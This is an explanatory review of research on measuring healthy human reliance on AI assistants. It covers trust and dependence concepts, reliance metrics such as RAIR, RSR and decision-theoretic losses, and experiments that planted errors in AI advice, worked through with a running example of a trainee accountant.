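# Measures of healthy human reliance on AI assistants

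## What counts as healthy reliance

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions, draft text, write computer code and hold conversations. People rely on an assistant when they act on its output or let it do part of a task. Researchers in psychology, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have begun to measure how well people do this. Much of their work concerns *appropriate reliance*, which means following the assistant when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Healthy reliance* is broader and also covers whether people keep their abilities and the support of other people, and whether they would, on reflection, endorse the way they use the assistant.

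Suppose Ruth, a trainee accountant, uses an AI assistant three times in one day. In the morning she asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her hay fever tablets. After lunch she uploads a client's accounts and asks for the two-page summary her manager wants by four o'clock. In the evening she describes a quarrel with a friend over an unpaid loan and asks what to write back.

The ibuprofen question has a correct answer, and relying well mostly means ending up with it. Ruth should accept the assistant's answer if it is right and reject it if it is wrong, and she can check it against the leaflet in the packet in a minute. The summary may be right in most places and wrong in one. Ruth puts her name to it, so she needs to check the figures against the accounts, and because she is a trainee, it also matters whether she could write the next one herself. There is no correct answer against which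 to check the message about the quarrel, and the assistant has only her side of the story. To judge her reliance here, one would want to know whether the message reflects her own view of the friendship and whether she still rings her sister about such things. A measure designed for the ibuprofen question would miss almost all of this.

### Reliance, trust and dependence

Most of the vocabulary comes from older research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named four ways people deal with automation. *Use* is an operator's voluntary choice to switch the automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead to biased decisions or a failure to monitor the machine. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by false alarms. When designers overlook how rare the danger is, most alarms are false, and people learn to ignore them.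 *Abuse* occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. It can promote both misuse and disuse, so a user's bad reliance may result from someone else's decision. If Ruth's manager brought in the assistant and then set deadlines that leave no time for checking, the manager is partly responsible for the errors she lets through.

Writers on AI assistants now usually speak of *over-reliance*, which is following the assistant when the person would have done better not to, and *under-reliance*, which is rejecting or ignoring it when following it would have been better. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes earlier cases of both with other kinds of automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before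 it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. In the model they borrow from social psychology, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. But trust doesn't always lead to reliance. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but have no time to engage it or find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth. People may also have to rely on a system they think little of, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Researchers therefore have only weak evidence if they infer reliance from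 a trust questionnaire or trust from a count of accepted suggestions.

Not all papers use the term this way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines reliance as a willingness or intent to rely on a system, which is an intention in the scheme above. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) uses the word only for observable actions. Two papers that report "reliance" can therefore have measured different things. The behavioural sense is safer, if only because it leaves a separate word for the attitude.

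Lee and See describe several ways trust can go wrong. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, large changes in capability barely affect the user's trust. Functional specificity is whether a person trusts particular functions rather than the system as a whole. Ruth might rightly trust an assistant to add up a column with a spreadsheet tool and doubt what it tells her about tax law from memory. If she trusts it equally for the ibuprofen, the accounts and the friend, she is probably miscalibrated somewhere, even if her average level of trust is about right. Trusting a system is not in itself a mistake. Lee and See observe that trust takes the place of supervision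 where direct observation is impractical, as it ordinarily is for anyone who asks a question because they don't know the answer.

Dependence is reliance that a person finds hard to give up, or that leaves them unable to manage without the assistant. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) separates an instrumental form from a relational one. Instrumental reliance is *offloading*, or handing over part of the mental work of a task. It becomes dependence when people come to need the model for tasks they could previously do alone. Relational reliance is turning to the model for company or emotional exchange, and it gradually becomes dependence as a person begins to put that exchange first. The instrumental definition doesn't cover Ruth, who has never written a client summary unaided. She has no earlier ability to lose, but she may end up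 just as unable to manage as someone who had the skill and lost it.

Research on companion chatbots uses the older terms even more broadly. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) uses "emotional overreliance" for behaviours that include treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, confiding vulnerable private matters to it and deferring to it about one's emotions. In many of these cases there is no incorrect output that the user should have rejected. The term still implies too much reliance, but without the standard that autopilot researchers had for judging how much is too much.

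### What researchers look for

Checking is one of three patterns of behaviour that recur in attempts to measure healthy reliance. A user who checks compares an answer with another source, runs the code or redoes a sum before acting on the result. How much checking is sensible depends on how much harm an error would do and how much effort the check takes, so verifying everything is not ideal. Researchers are interested in checking because results alone may not reveal it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* points out that measures based only on outcomes cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". If two people accept the same correct answer, one after weighing it and the other without reading to the end, they get the same score.

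Researchers also look at whether people keep human sources of support, such as friends, family, colleagues or a doctor. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) draws on the literature on companionship to give several reasons why this matters even when the assistant's advice is good. Healthy human relationships are reciprocal, with each person hearing the other's fears and memories. They also build a shared history over years and require negotiation and sacrifice. Ruth's friend can be hurt by her message, forgive her, and ask for a favour next month, and the assistant can do none of this. That does not make an evening's conversation with an assistant bad for her, but researchers should measure whether she still has other people in her life and still turns to them.

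The remaining pattern is independent judgement, which means that a person can still form their own view, and does. This differs from checking, because Ruth could confirm every fact in the assistant's reply about the loan and still adopt wholesale its conclusion that the friend has treated her badly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, makes a similar distinction. It classes seeking an AI's reassurance or permission before a decision as delegating judgement, and records this separately from depending on the AI being available. OpenAI includes something close to independent judgement, which it calls human agency, among the five values in its guidance for its models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose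 and act for themselves.

Heavy use is not necessarily unhealthy, although hours, messages and active days are the easiest things for a company to count. *Who's in Charge?* makes this distinction in its instructions for a *classifier*, a program that labels conversations. The instructions list what does not count as dependency: intensive exchanges of 30 to more than 100 messages on a complex task, extensive technical use, and questions about many areas of life from someone who functions independently. Extended emotional processing does not count either if the person keeps other supports and is otherwise managing.

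Low use can also hide unhealthy reliance. Someone who opens an assistant once a month, asks whether to leave a marriage and does what the reply suggests will hardly register in a usage log. Checking answers adds messages, so a user who asks for the source, questions a figure and requests the opposing case will look heavier in the log than one who copies the first answer and leaves. OpenAI has said that less time in its product can be a sign of success. A sharp rise in one person's use may be a reason to look at how they use the assistant, but it doesn't by itself show that their reliance is unhealthy.

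### Healthy by what standard

These patterns define what a researcher should observe, but not why the patterns are desirable. At least four different standards are used to answer that question.

One standard for healthy reliance, the closest to the old automation research, is whether it leads to better decisions. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a synthesis written at Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, offers a practical version, in which reliance is appropriate when the person and the AI together perform better than either would alone. This version is appealing because it can be computed, but it can fail people who rely on AI sensibly. If the assistant is nearly perfect at a task, it is sensible to always follow it, yet the pair then performs only as well as the assistant alone and fails the test.

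Reliance can be judged by the outcome of each decision or by the strategy behind it. Passi and colleagues take an example from Fok and Weld in which a person has been right 60% of the time on some task and an AI 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI, which makes one of its rare errors. The reliance was inappropriate if judged by outcome but appropriate if judged by strategy, because the person could expect the AI to do better. Over 100,000 such decisions, following the AI would lead to about one error and deciding alone to about 40,000, which supports judging by strategy. But that requires knowing how good the AI is at *this kind* of task. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) builds this requirement into its definition of over-reliance on language models, as relying on them beyond their warranted capabilities. Experimenters who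 know the right answers can turn these ideas into formal measures, but Ruth's quarrel offers little basis for judging either outcome or strategy.

Under the kept abilities standard, reliance is healthy if the person could still do the work without the assistant. This overlaps with the better decisions standard, since people need some knowledge of a task to notice an assistant's mistakes, but it also applies when every output is correct. Its weakness is that it doesn't specify which abilities are worth keeping. People have given up long division to calculators without much regret, and if every such loss counted as a harm, most tools would be considered harmful.

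Wellbeing is a broader standard that covers how the person's life is going, including their mood, relationships and prospects. By this standard, Ruth's evening conversation might count as healthy because it calmed her down, or unhealthy because a year of such evenings left her with fewer friends. The period a researcher chooses can determine the result. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues for aiming at flourishing as well as avoiding harm, but warns that an assistant optimised for a narrow proxy of success may end up "paternalistically narrowing the user's moral horizon". Measuring wellbeing also requires someone to decide what a good life contains, and the user usually doesn't make that decision.

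The last of the four leaves the decision to the user. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a long statement of the values and conduct that Anthropic intends for its AI model, Claude, and Anthropic trains Claude on it. It states that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Askell and colleagues treat the case differently if the person has said that they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, they want Claude to give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

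This is the most flexible of the standards, and probably the hardest to measure. It requires predicting what a person *would* endorse, and it matters who makes the prediction. The same problem arises in OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allows models to raise considerations that a user might later wish they had weighed, such as regret over an angry email. The models should support the user's reflection, but may not treat a prediction of the user's conclusion as a choice the user has already made. Researchers can ask people directly, but people can tick a survey box without reflecting. A deeper worry is that long reliance may have weakened the independent judgement people would need to decide whether they endorse it.

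Besides endorsement, Askell and colleagues later use a second criterion. They accept that people can healthily depend on sources they cannot check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the source is reliable and that people's trust in it responds to its reliability. This criterion is very close to calibration, which Lee and See described some twenty years earlier.

The standards differ, though they often agree. For example, a shopkeeper who for years wrote to his French suppliers in laborious French now has an assistant write the letters. They contain fewer mistakes, he gets home earlier, and if pressed he says that he never liked writing them and is glad to have stopped. He is relying well by the standards of better decisions, wellbeing and endorsement, but not by the standard of kept abilities, because his French is getting worse.

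It seems right to side with the shopkeeper, but only under certain conditions. If his French gets so poor that he would miss a wrong delivery date in a letter sent under his name, relying on the assistant may start to make his decisions worse. He accepted losing the language, but perhaps not the errors he can no longer see. He may also want the skill back if his daughter marries into a family in Lyon. It also matters that any harm from his reliance would fall mostly on him. A nurse who gladly stopped working out drug doses by hand might endorse her reliance just as sincerely, but her patients would have reason to want more than her endorsement.

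### Construct, reliability and validity

Whichever standard researchers adopt, they cannot directly observe the property they want to measure, such as independent judgement. They can observe only behaviour, for example that a participant changed her answer on four out of ten questions after seeing the assistant's. Psychologists call the property the *construct* and distinguish it from the score meant to measure it.

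*Reliability* is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. If Ruth fills in a questionnaire about dependence on Tuesday and again on Thursday after two uneventful days, her scores should be close. If two people read the same conversation and label it for signs of dependence, their labels should match. (The word has nothing to do with whether the assistant is reliable, though both senses turn up in the same papers.)

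*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct for a given use. Hours of use are a very reliable measure, since a server clock gives the same total every time someone checks it, but they have poor validity as an indicator of dependence for the reasons above. Appropriate reliance has a more basic problem, which is that the construct itself is unsettled. Raees and Papangelis describe the constructs in that literature as still fragmented and note that researchers use the term interchangeably with appropriate trust. They also explain that simple agreement with an AI reveals little, because it does not show whether the advice influenced the person or whether they would have given the same answer without it.

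Because validity is defined "for a given use," a score can be valid for one purpose but not another. A score might be sound enough to show that, across ten thousand users, one version of an assistant leads more people to become dependent than another does, but still be far too noisy to justify telling Ruth that she has a problem.

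## Decision experiments with known answers

Appropriate reliance is easiest to measure when experimenters know the correct answer to every question. Most experiments of this kind adapt the judge-advisor system from older psychological research on human advice, replacing the human advisor with an AI. A person makes a decision, receives the AI's advice and then decides again.

Suppose Ruth takes part in one of these experiments. The experimenters show her 100 business expenses, one at a time, and ask whether the client can deduct each from tax. After she answers, she sees the AI's answer, perhaps with an explanation. She then keeps or changes her own. At the end, the experimenters check her first answer, the AI's answer and her final answer for each expense against the correct one.

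They need the first answer to tell whether the AI changed her mind or merely confirmed it.

Her results might look like this:

| Before Ruth sees the advice | Questions | What she then does |
|---|---|---|
| Both Ruth and the AI are right | 50 | Keeps her answer |
| Only Ruth is right | 10 | Keeps her answer on 4, switches on 6 |
| Only the AI is right | 30 | Switches on 21, keeps her answer on 9 |
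| Both are wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer |

Ruth gets 60 questions right on her own, and the AI gets 80. With its help she gets 75: the 50 they both got right, 21 where she switched to the AI's correct answer, and 4 where she rightly kept her own. That is much better than 60, but she would have scored 80 by copying the AI every time. She would have scored 90 if she could always have told which of them was right when they disagreed. They both got the other ten wrong, and because these are yes/no questions, they gave the same wrong answer, so she had no reason to reconsider.

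### Switches, rates and ratios

The simplest measure is the *switch fraction*, the share of first answers that people change after seeing the advice. Ruth changes 27 of her 100 answers, or 27%. The AI agreed with 60 of her answers and so gave her no reason to change them. Dividing by the 40 disagreements instead is often more useful, and gives 67.5%.

When the answers are numbers, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the *weight of advice*:

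weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

If Ruth estimates a tax bill at £4,000, the AI estimates £5,000 and she settles on £4,700, the weight is 0.7. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. On yes/no questions the weight can only be 0 or 1, so her average over the 40 disagreements is again 0.675. The formula is undefined when the advice matches her first answer, because it would divide by zero.

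Both measures describe how far advice moves people, whether or not the advice is correct. To account for correctness, researchers have traditionally computed two rates. The over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person ends up giving, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that the person ends up rejecting. The AI is wrong on 20 of Ruth's questions and she ends up agreeing with it on 16, so her over-reliance rate is 80%. It is right on 80 and she rejects 9 of those answers, so her under-reliance rate is 11%.

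The 80% is misleading, though. On 10 of those 16 questions Ruth had already given the wrong answer before she saw the AI's. It failed to correct her, but it didn't lead her astray. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this difference matters ethically as well as statistically, and they leave out every question on which the person and the AI start in agreement. They then compute two ratios from the rest:

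relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Ruth's RAIR is 21/30, or 0.70, and her RSR is 4/10, or 0.40. She therefore over-relies in 60% of the cases where she could over-rely and under-relies in 30% of the cases where she could under-rely. Her behaviour hasn't changed, but changing the denominator has cut her over-reliance rate by a quarter and nearly tripled her under-reliance rate. Two papers can easily differ by this much without either being wrong.

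A RAIR and an RSR of 1 would be perfect, but Schemmer and colleagues regard that as a theoretical goal because some AI errors have no pattern that a person could spot. Neither ratio means much without the other. Someone who always copies the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. Someone who tosses a coin at each disagreement will get about 0.5 on both. In all three cases the ratios add up to about 1, as they do whenever the decision to switch is unrelated to who is right. Ruth's add up to 1.1. She switches on 70% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 60% of those where it is wrong, so she is only slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

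Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had counted most towards it. RAIR was 30% without highlighting and 39% with it, while RSR hardly differed (72% and 69%). An RSR of 72% means that people without highlighting gave up a correct answer 28% of the time, almost as often as they gave up an incorrect one (30%). That looks more like a habit of sticking with one's first answer than an ability to spot errors, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlighting, the figures were 31% and 39%, so the explanations may have helped people tell good advice from bad slightly better.

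### How often to follow, and when

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the idea behind all these rates, that appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Using that definition means judging Ruth by the outcome of each decision, but when she decides, she can only estimate which answer is more likely to be correct. RAIR and RSR also depend on hindsight.

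The usual definition also combines two kinds of mistake. A person can follow the AI too often or too rarely because she misjudges its accuracy, or she can follow it on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues point out that the remedies differ. Telling people the AI's true accuracy may be enough if they have misjudged it. If they already know it but don't look closely at individual cases, they may need better incentives or an interface that makes them stop and think.

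Mixing the two can produce contradictory diagnoses. Ruth scores higher with the AI than without it, but lower than the AI alone, which suggests that she should follow it more. Yet her RSR is much lower than her RAIR, which suggests that her main fault is following it too readily. Guo and colleagues found this pattern in published studies. Another criticism is that each case counts only as a success or a failure, although wrongly following an AI is a much smaller mistake when it was about as likely to be right as the person than when it was far less likely.

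Their alternative begins with a *reliance level*, the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from her own. Ruth's is 27/40, or 0.675. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information (the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer) and correct beliefs about how that information relates to the truth. A person over-relies if her level is above this and under-relies if it is below. Over-reliance can therefore be identified only from a series of decisions.

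Guo and colleagues then measure what the mistakes cost, using four scores:

- The *baseline* is what someone would get by always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- The *benchmark* is what the ideal decision-maker would get.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the best that an ideal decision-maker could do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but could choose the occasions.
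- The *actual score* is the real person's.

Reliance loss is the drop from the benchmark to the constrained benchmark, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the further drop to the actual score, which comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions. Both are divided by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is the most that combining the person and the AI could add.

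An ideal user who could always tell who was right would follow the AI on 30 of the 40 disagreements and score 90. The appropriate level is therefore 0.75, and Ruth, at 0.675, slightly under-relies. An ideal user who could follow the AI only 27 times, as Ruth did, would choose 27 of the 30 questions where the AI was right. She would keep her own answer on the other 13 and be right on 10 of them, scoring 50 + 27 + 10 = 87. Ruth therefore lost 3 points through her rate of following and 12 through poor discrimination. The benchmark is 10 points above the baseline of 80, so as shares of that gap the two losses are 0.3 and 1.2. They add up to more than 1 because Ruth did worse with the AI's help than she would have done by copying it.

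The 3 points are what somebody with perfect discrimination would lose by following the AI as often as Ruth does. Ruth herself could gain more than that, 5 points, by following it every time, because a person who discriminates poorly ought to follow a better-informed advisor more often than a person who discriminates perfectly.

It is also odd to assume that the ideal user always knows who is right, since that brings back the hindsight Guo and colleagues wanted to remove. In their framework, this assumption gives only an upper bound on the benchmark. They use it when every case is different, as with written reviews, because they then cannot estimate from the data how often the AI is right on similar cases. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, assume the ideal user knows only how each group tends to turn out, and check the grouping on data they had set aside.

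The choice makes a large difference to Ruth's result. If nothing about the expenses or the AI's answers hinted at who was right, an ideal user would know only that the AI is right in three disagreements out of four. She would follow it every time and score 80. The appropriate level would then be 1, and Ruth would be heavily under-relying. Someone who followed the AI on 27 disagreements chosen at random would average 73.5, so Ruth's 75 would suggest slight luck or a slight hint.

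A more realistic assumption lies somewhere in between. Suppose the AI's explanation was visibly muddled on 8 of the 40 disagreements, and the AI was right on only 2 of those 8. An ideal user would keep her own answer on those 8, follow the AI on the other 32 and score 84. If this ideal user could follow the AI only 27 times, she would average about 80. Ruth would then have lost about 4 points through her rate of following and 5 through poor discrimination, compared with 3 and 12 under the assumption of perfect knowledge. The estimate of how badly she discriminates therefore depends on what we assume she could have noticed.

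Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations improved people's performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. The re-analysis found that people did follow the AI more often than an ideal user would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. People therefore needed help seeing where this AI tended to fail, and explanations that lowered their trust in general would have done little good.

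Another experiment, by Lai and Tan, used hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing from their judgement, so the study had little chance of finding that a person and an AI did better together than the AI alone. Telling people the AI's accuracy led to about the same reliance loss as showing them a heatmap of important words, but a smaller discrimination loss. This is a little surprising, since an accuracy figure, unlike a heatmap, is the same for every review. For all three experiments, Guo and colleagues mainly used the upper bound, which assumes near-perfect hindsight, but they report that their conclusions also held with the lower bound.

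Unlike RAIR and RSR, the framework requires researchers to specify what an ideal user could have known, and reasonable people will specify it differently. Counting the cases in Ruth's table takes a minute and requires no such assumption. A sensible compromise would be to publish the counts, which anyone can use to calculate the ratios and the hindsight version of the losses.

### The measures in use

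Raees and Papangelis looked at which measures researchers choose. They searched for studies published since 2018 and found 22 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. The table gives the number of studies that used each measure, alongside Ruth's result.

| Measure | Studies (of 22) | Ruth's result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 16 | 75% |
| Over-reliance | 13 | 80%, or 60% without the initial agreements |
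| RAIR | 10 | 0.70 |
| RSR | 9 | 0.40 |
| Under-reliance | 8 | 11%, or 30% without the initial agreements |
| Agreement fraction (final answers that match the AI's) | 8 | 87% |
| Switch fraction | 8 | 27% |
| Accuracy where person and AI first disagreed | 5 | 62.5% |

(Ruth's agreement fraction equals her constrained benchmark only by coincidence.) Several of these numbers could seem alarming or reassuring on their own. For example, Ruth and the AI agreed on 60 of the questions before she saw its answers, so an agreement fraction of 87% doesn't by itself show that she accepts whatever the AI tells her.

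Raees and Papangelis sort the studies into three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies take what they call the traditional view and compare only the AI's answer with the person's final answer. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues and also consider the person's first answer. The remaining two take a "dominance" view, from Cabitza and colleagues, based on whether the technology's influence on the person does good or harm. These views can classify the same behavior differently. When a person starts out wrong, sees a correct answer and adopts it, Schemmer and colleagues call this correct AI reliance, while the dominance view's term is "beneficial over-reliance". When the person and the AI are both wrong from the start and the person doesn't change her answer, this is over-reliance in the traditional view, but Schemmer and colleagues leave it out of their count.

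Twenty of the 22 studies also asked people for ratings, such as how much they trusted the AI or how confident they felt. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings are poor guides to appropriate reliance, partly because people can rate a system highly simply for agreeing with them. In the hotel review experiment, for example, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, even though people with highlighting accepted correct advice noticeably more often.

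### Planting errors

Researchers plant mistakes in an assistant's answers to study how people respond to wrong advice, because current language models make few mistakes on simple test questions.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven such problems. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in the same window. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short, confident explanation.

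People who worked alone got 46% of the problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was set to be correct and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80%. They were also more confident than people who worked alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt the AI's answer in place of their own reasoning and hardly examine that answer.

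The 80% should be interpreted carefully because Shaw and Nave did not ask people for a first answer. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that people tend to think of anyway, and those who worked alone got more than half of the problems wrong. Many who followed the faulty advice would probably have made the same mistake without it, like Ruth on the ten questions where she and the AI were both wrong. The comparison with people who had no chatbot is more informative. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 points over all problems, or by about 27 points when people opened the chatbot, if it made no difference when they left it closed. That is still a large effect, but much smaller than 80% suggests. These data also don't show which people weighed the explanation and which never read it.

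In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them after each problem whether they had been right. These people rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured the effect of feedback separately. Their participants, all psychology undergraduates, first answered 30 hard two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, and answered those again. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for and instructed it to be as persuasive as possible. In the first four conversations, the model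 argued for the right answer every time for one group, half the time for another, and never for a third. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of those whose assistant had been right on the first four accepted its answer, as did 61% of those whose assistant had been wrong on all four. In the second experiment, nobody learned the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

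Participants felt least sure about the fifth question, so giving way on it may have been sensible. In a third experiment with 420 people, Jones and colleagues therefore chose the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and had the assistant argue for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of participants gave up their correct answer if the assistant had been right before, and 21% did so if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all conditions, the assistant persuaded participants 42% of the time in conversation and 17% of the time when they saw only a one-line message naming the supposed correct answer.

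Because the questions had two options and participants had already answered them, RAIR and RSR can be calculated directly from these data. On the fifth question in the first experiment, participants accepted the assistant's answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% of the time when it was false. The resulting RAIR of 0.76 and RSR of 0.18 add up to slightly less than 1, so participants showed no ability to tell good advice from bad. They did better in their first conversation, which was about a question they had felt sure of. In that conversation, across the first two experiments, they accepted 84% of true answers and 57% of false ones, for a RAIR of 0.84 and an RSR of 0.43. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who know little about a question have little basis for detecting a false answer. If so, telling good advice from bad depends partly on the abilities people keep, and a measure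 of appropriate reliance will fall as those abilities fade.

Jones and colleagues also allow for the chance that an unsure person would change her answer when asked a second time, even without advice, which RAIR and RSR leave out. They estimate this chance as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, so it ranges from zero for someone who is certain to one half for someone with no idea. On the questions participants felt least sure about, this baseline averaged 40%, so a good part of the switching might have happened without advice.

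Here too, participants' ratings did not match their behaviour. Those who received no feedback rated the assistant that was always wrong as making more errors than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. The main reservation about these experiments is that the assistant was set up to deceive people. An ordinary assistant's mistakes may be easier to catch because it has no instructions to win the argument, or harder to catch because the rest of its answer is sound.

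Doctors do better than undergraduates, but planted errors affect them too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 85% and those given flawed advice averaged 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

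No group worked without the AI, so we can't tell how much of the 14-point gap is harm from the errors and how much is help that one group didn't get. Even a doctor who relied on ChatGPT perfectly would have scored higher with the error-free version, because good advice contains information that bad advice lacks. Shaw and Nave could separate the harm from the missing help because some of their participants had no chatbot.

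*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy in a follow-up trial. The trial again used six cases with errors in three, this time with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on the views of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors without these cues, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the benchmark figure should mostly affect how often doctors follow the AI, and the traffic light should help them choose when. The same doctors received both, so the trial can't show which one worked, though the re-analysis of Bansal and colleagues' data suggests it was more likely the traffic light.

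### Rare errors, missing first answers and open questions

In most of these experiments the AI was wrong about half the time. Schemmer and colleagues used a program that classified 86% of hotel reviews correctly, but they chose reviews for the experiment so that it was wrong on half of them. They needed these failures because calculating an RSR requires cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right. A participant who correctly guessed the program's 86% accuracy and sensibly followed it every time would therefore have scored 50%.

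Experimenters also set the error rate, at a lower level, in an older study of mammograms. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. These results raise concern about radiologists' ability to catch errors, but they do not show how many errors would get through in a hospital, which also depends on how often the real system is wrong.

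A realistic error rate would create a different difficulty. If an assistant is wrong once in a hundred answers, Ruth would have to answer about a thousand questions to see ten errors, and she would get some of those ten questions wrong herself. Even her RSR of 0.40 is based on only ten questions, so the usual margin of error runs from about 0.17 to 0.69. In the hotel review experiment, each person's RSR was probably based on four or five reviews. Averages over hundreds of people can still be reliable, but researchers should not use scores like these to tell one participant that she relies on AI badly.

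Outside the laboratory, people rarely write down an answer before they consult an assistant, and often they don't have one. Ruth asked about ibuprofen because she didn't know. Asking for a first answer may also change what people do next by making them think about the problem and perhaps commit to a view. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in the third experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed. Participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, while others made their own first. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups, but Guo and colleagues think the comparison deserves another look because the groups' best achievable scores differed. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for a first answer at least some of the time, so the literature mostly describes people who have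 just worked on the problem themselves.

Experiments that make people choose between two answers also prevent them from saying they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people become less willing to say so when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and they are paid to be accurate. For someone who would otherwise have stopped and asked a colleague, this could be the most important effect of the advice, but in a yes/no experiment it would look like an ordinary wrong answer.

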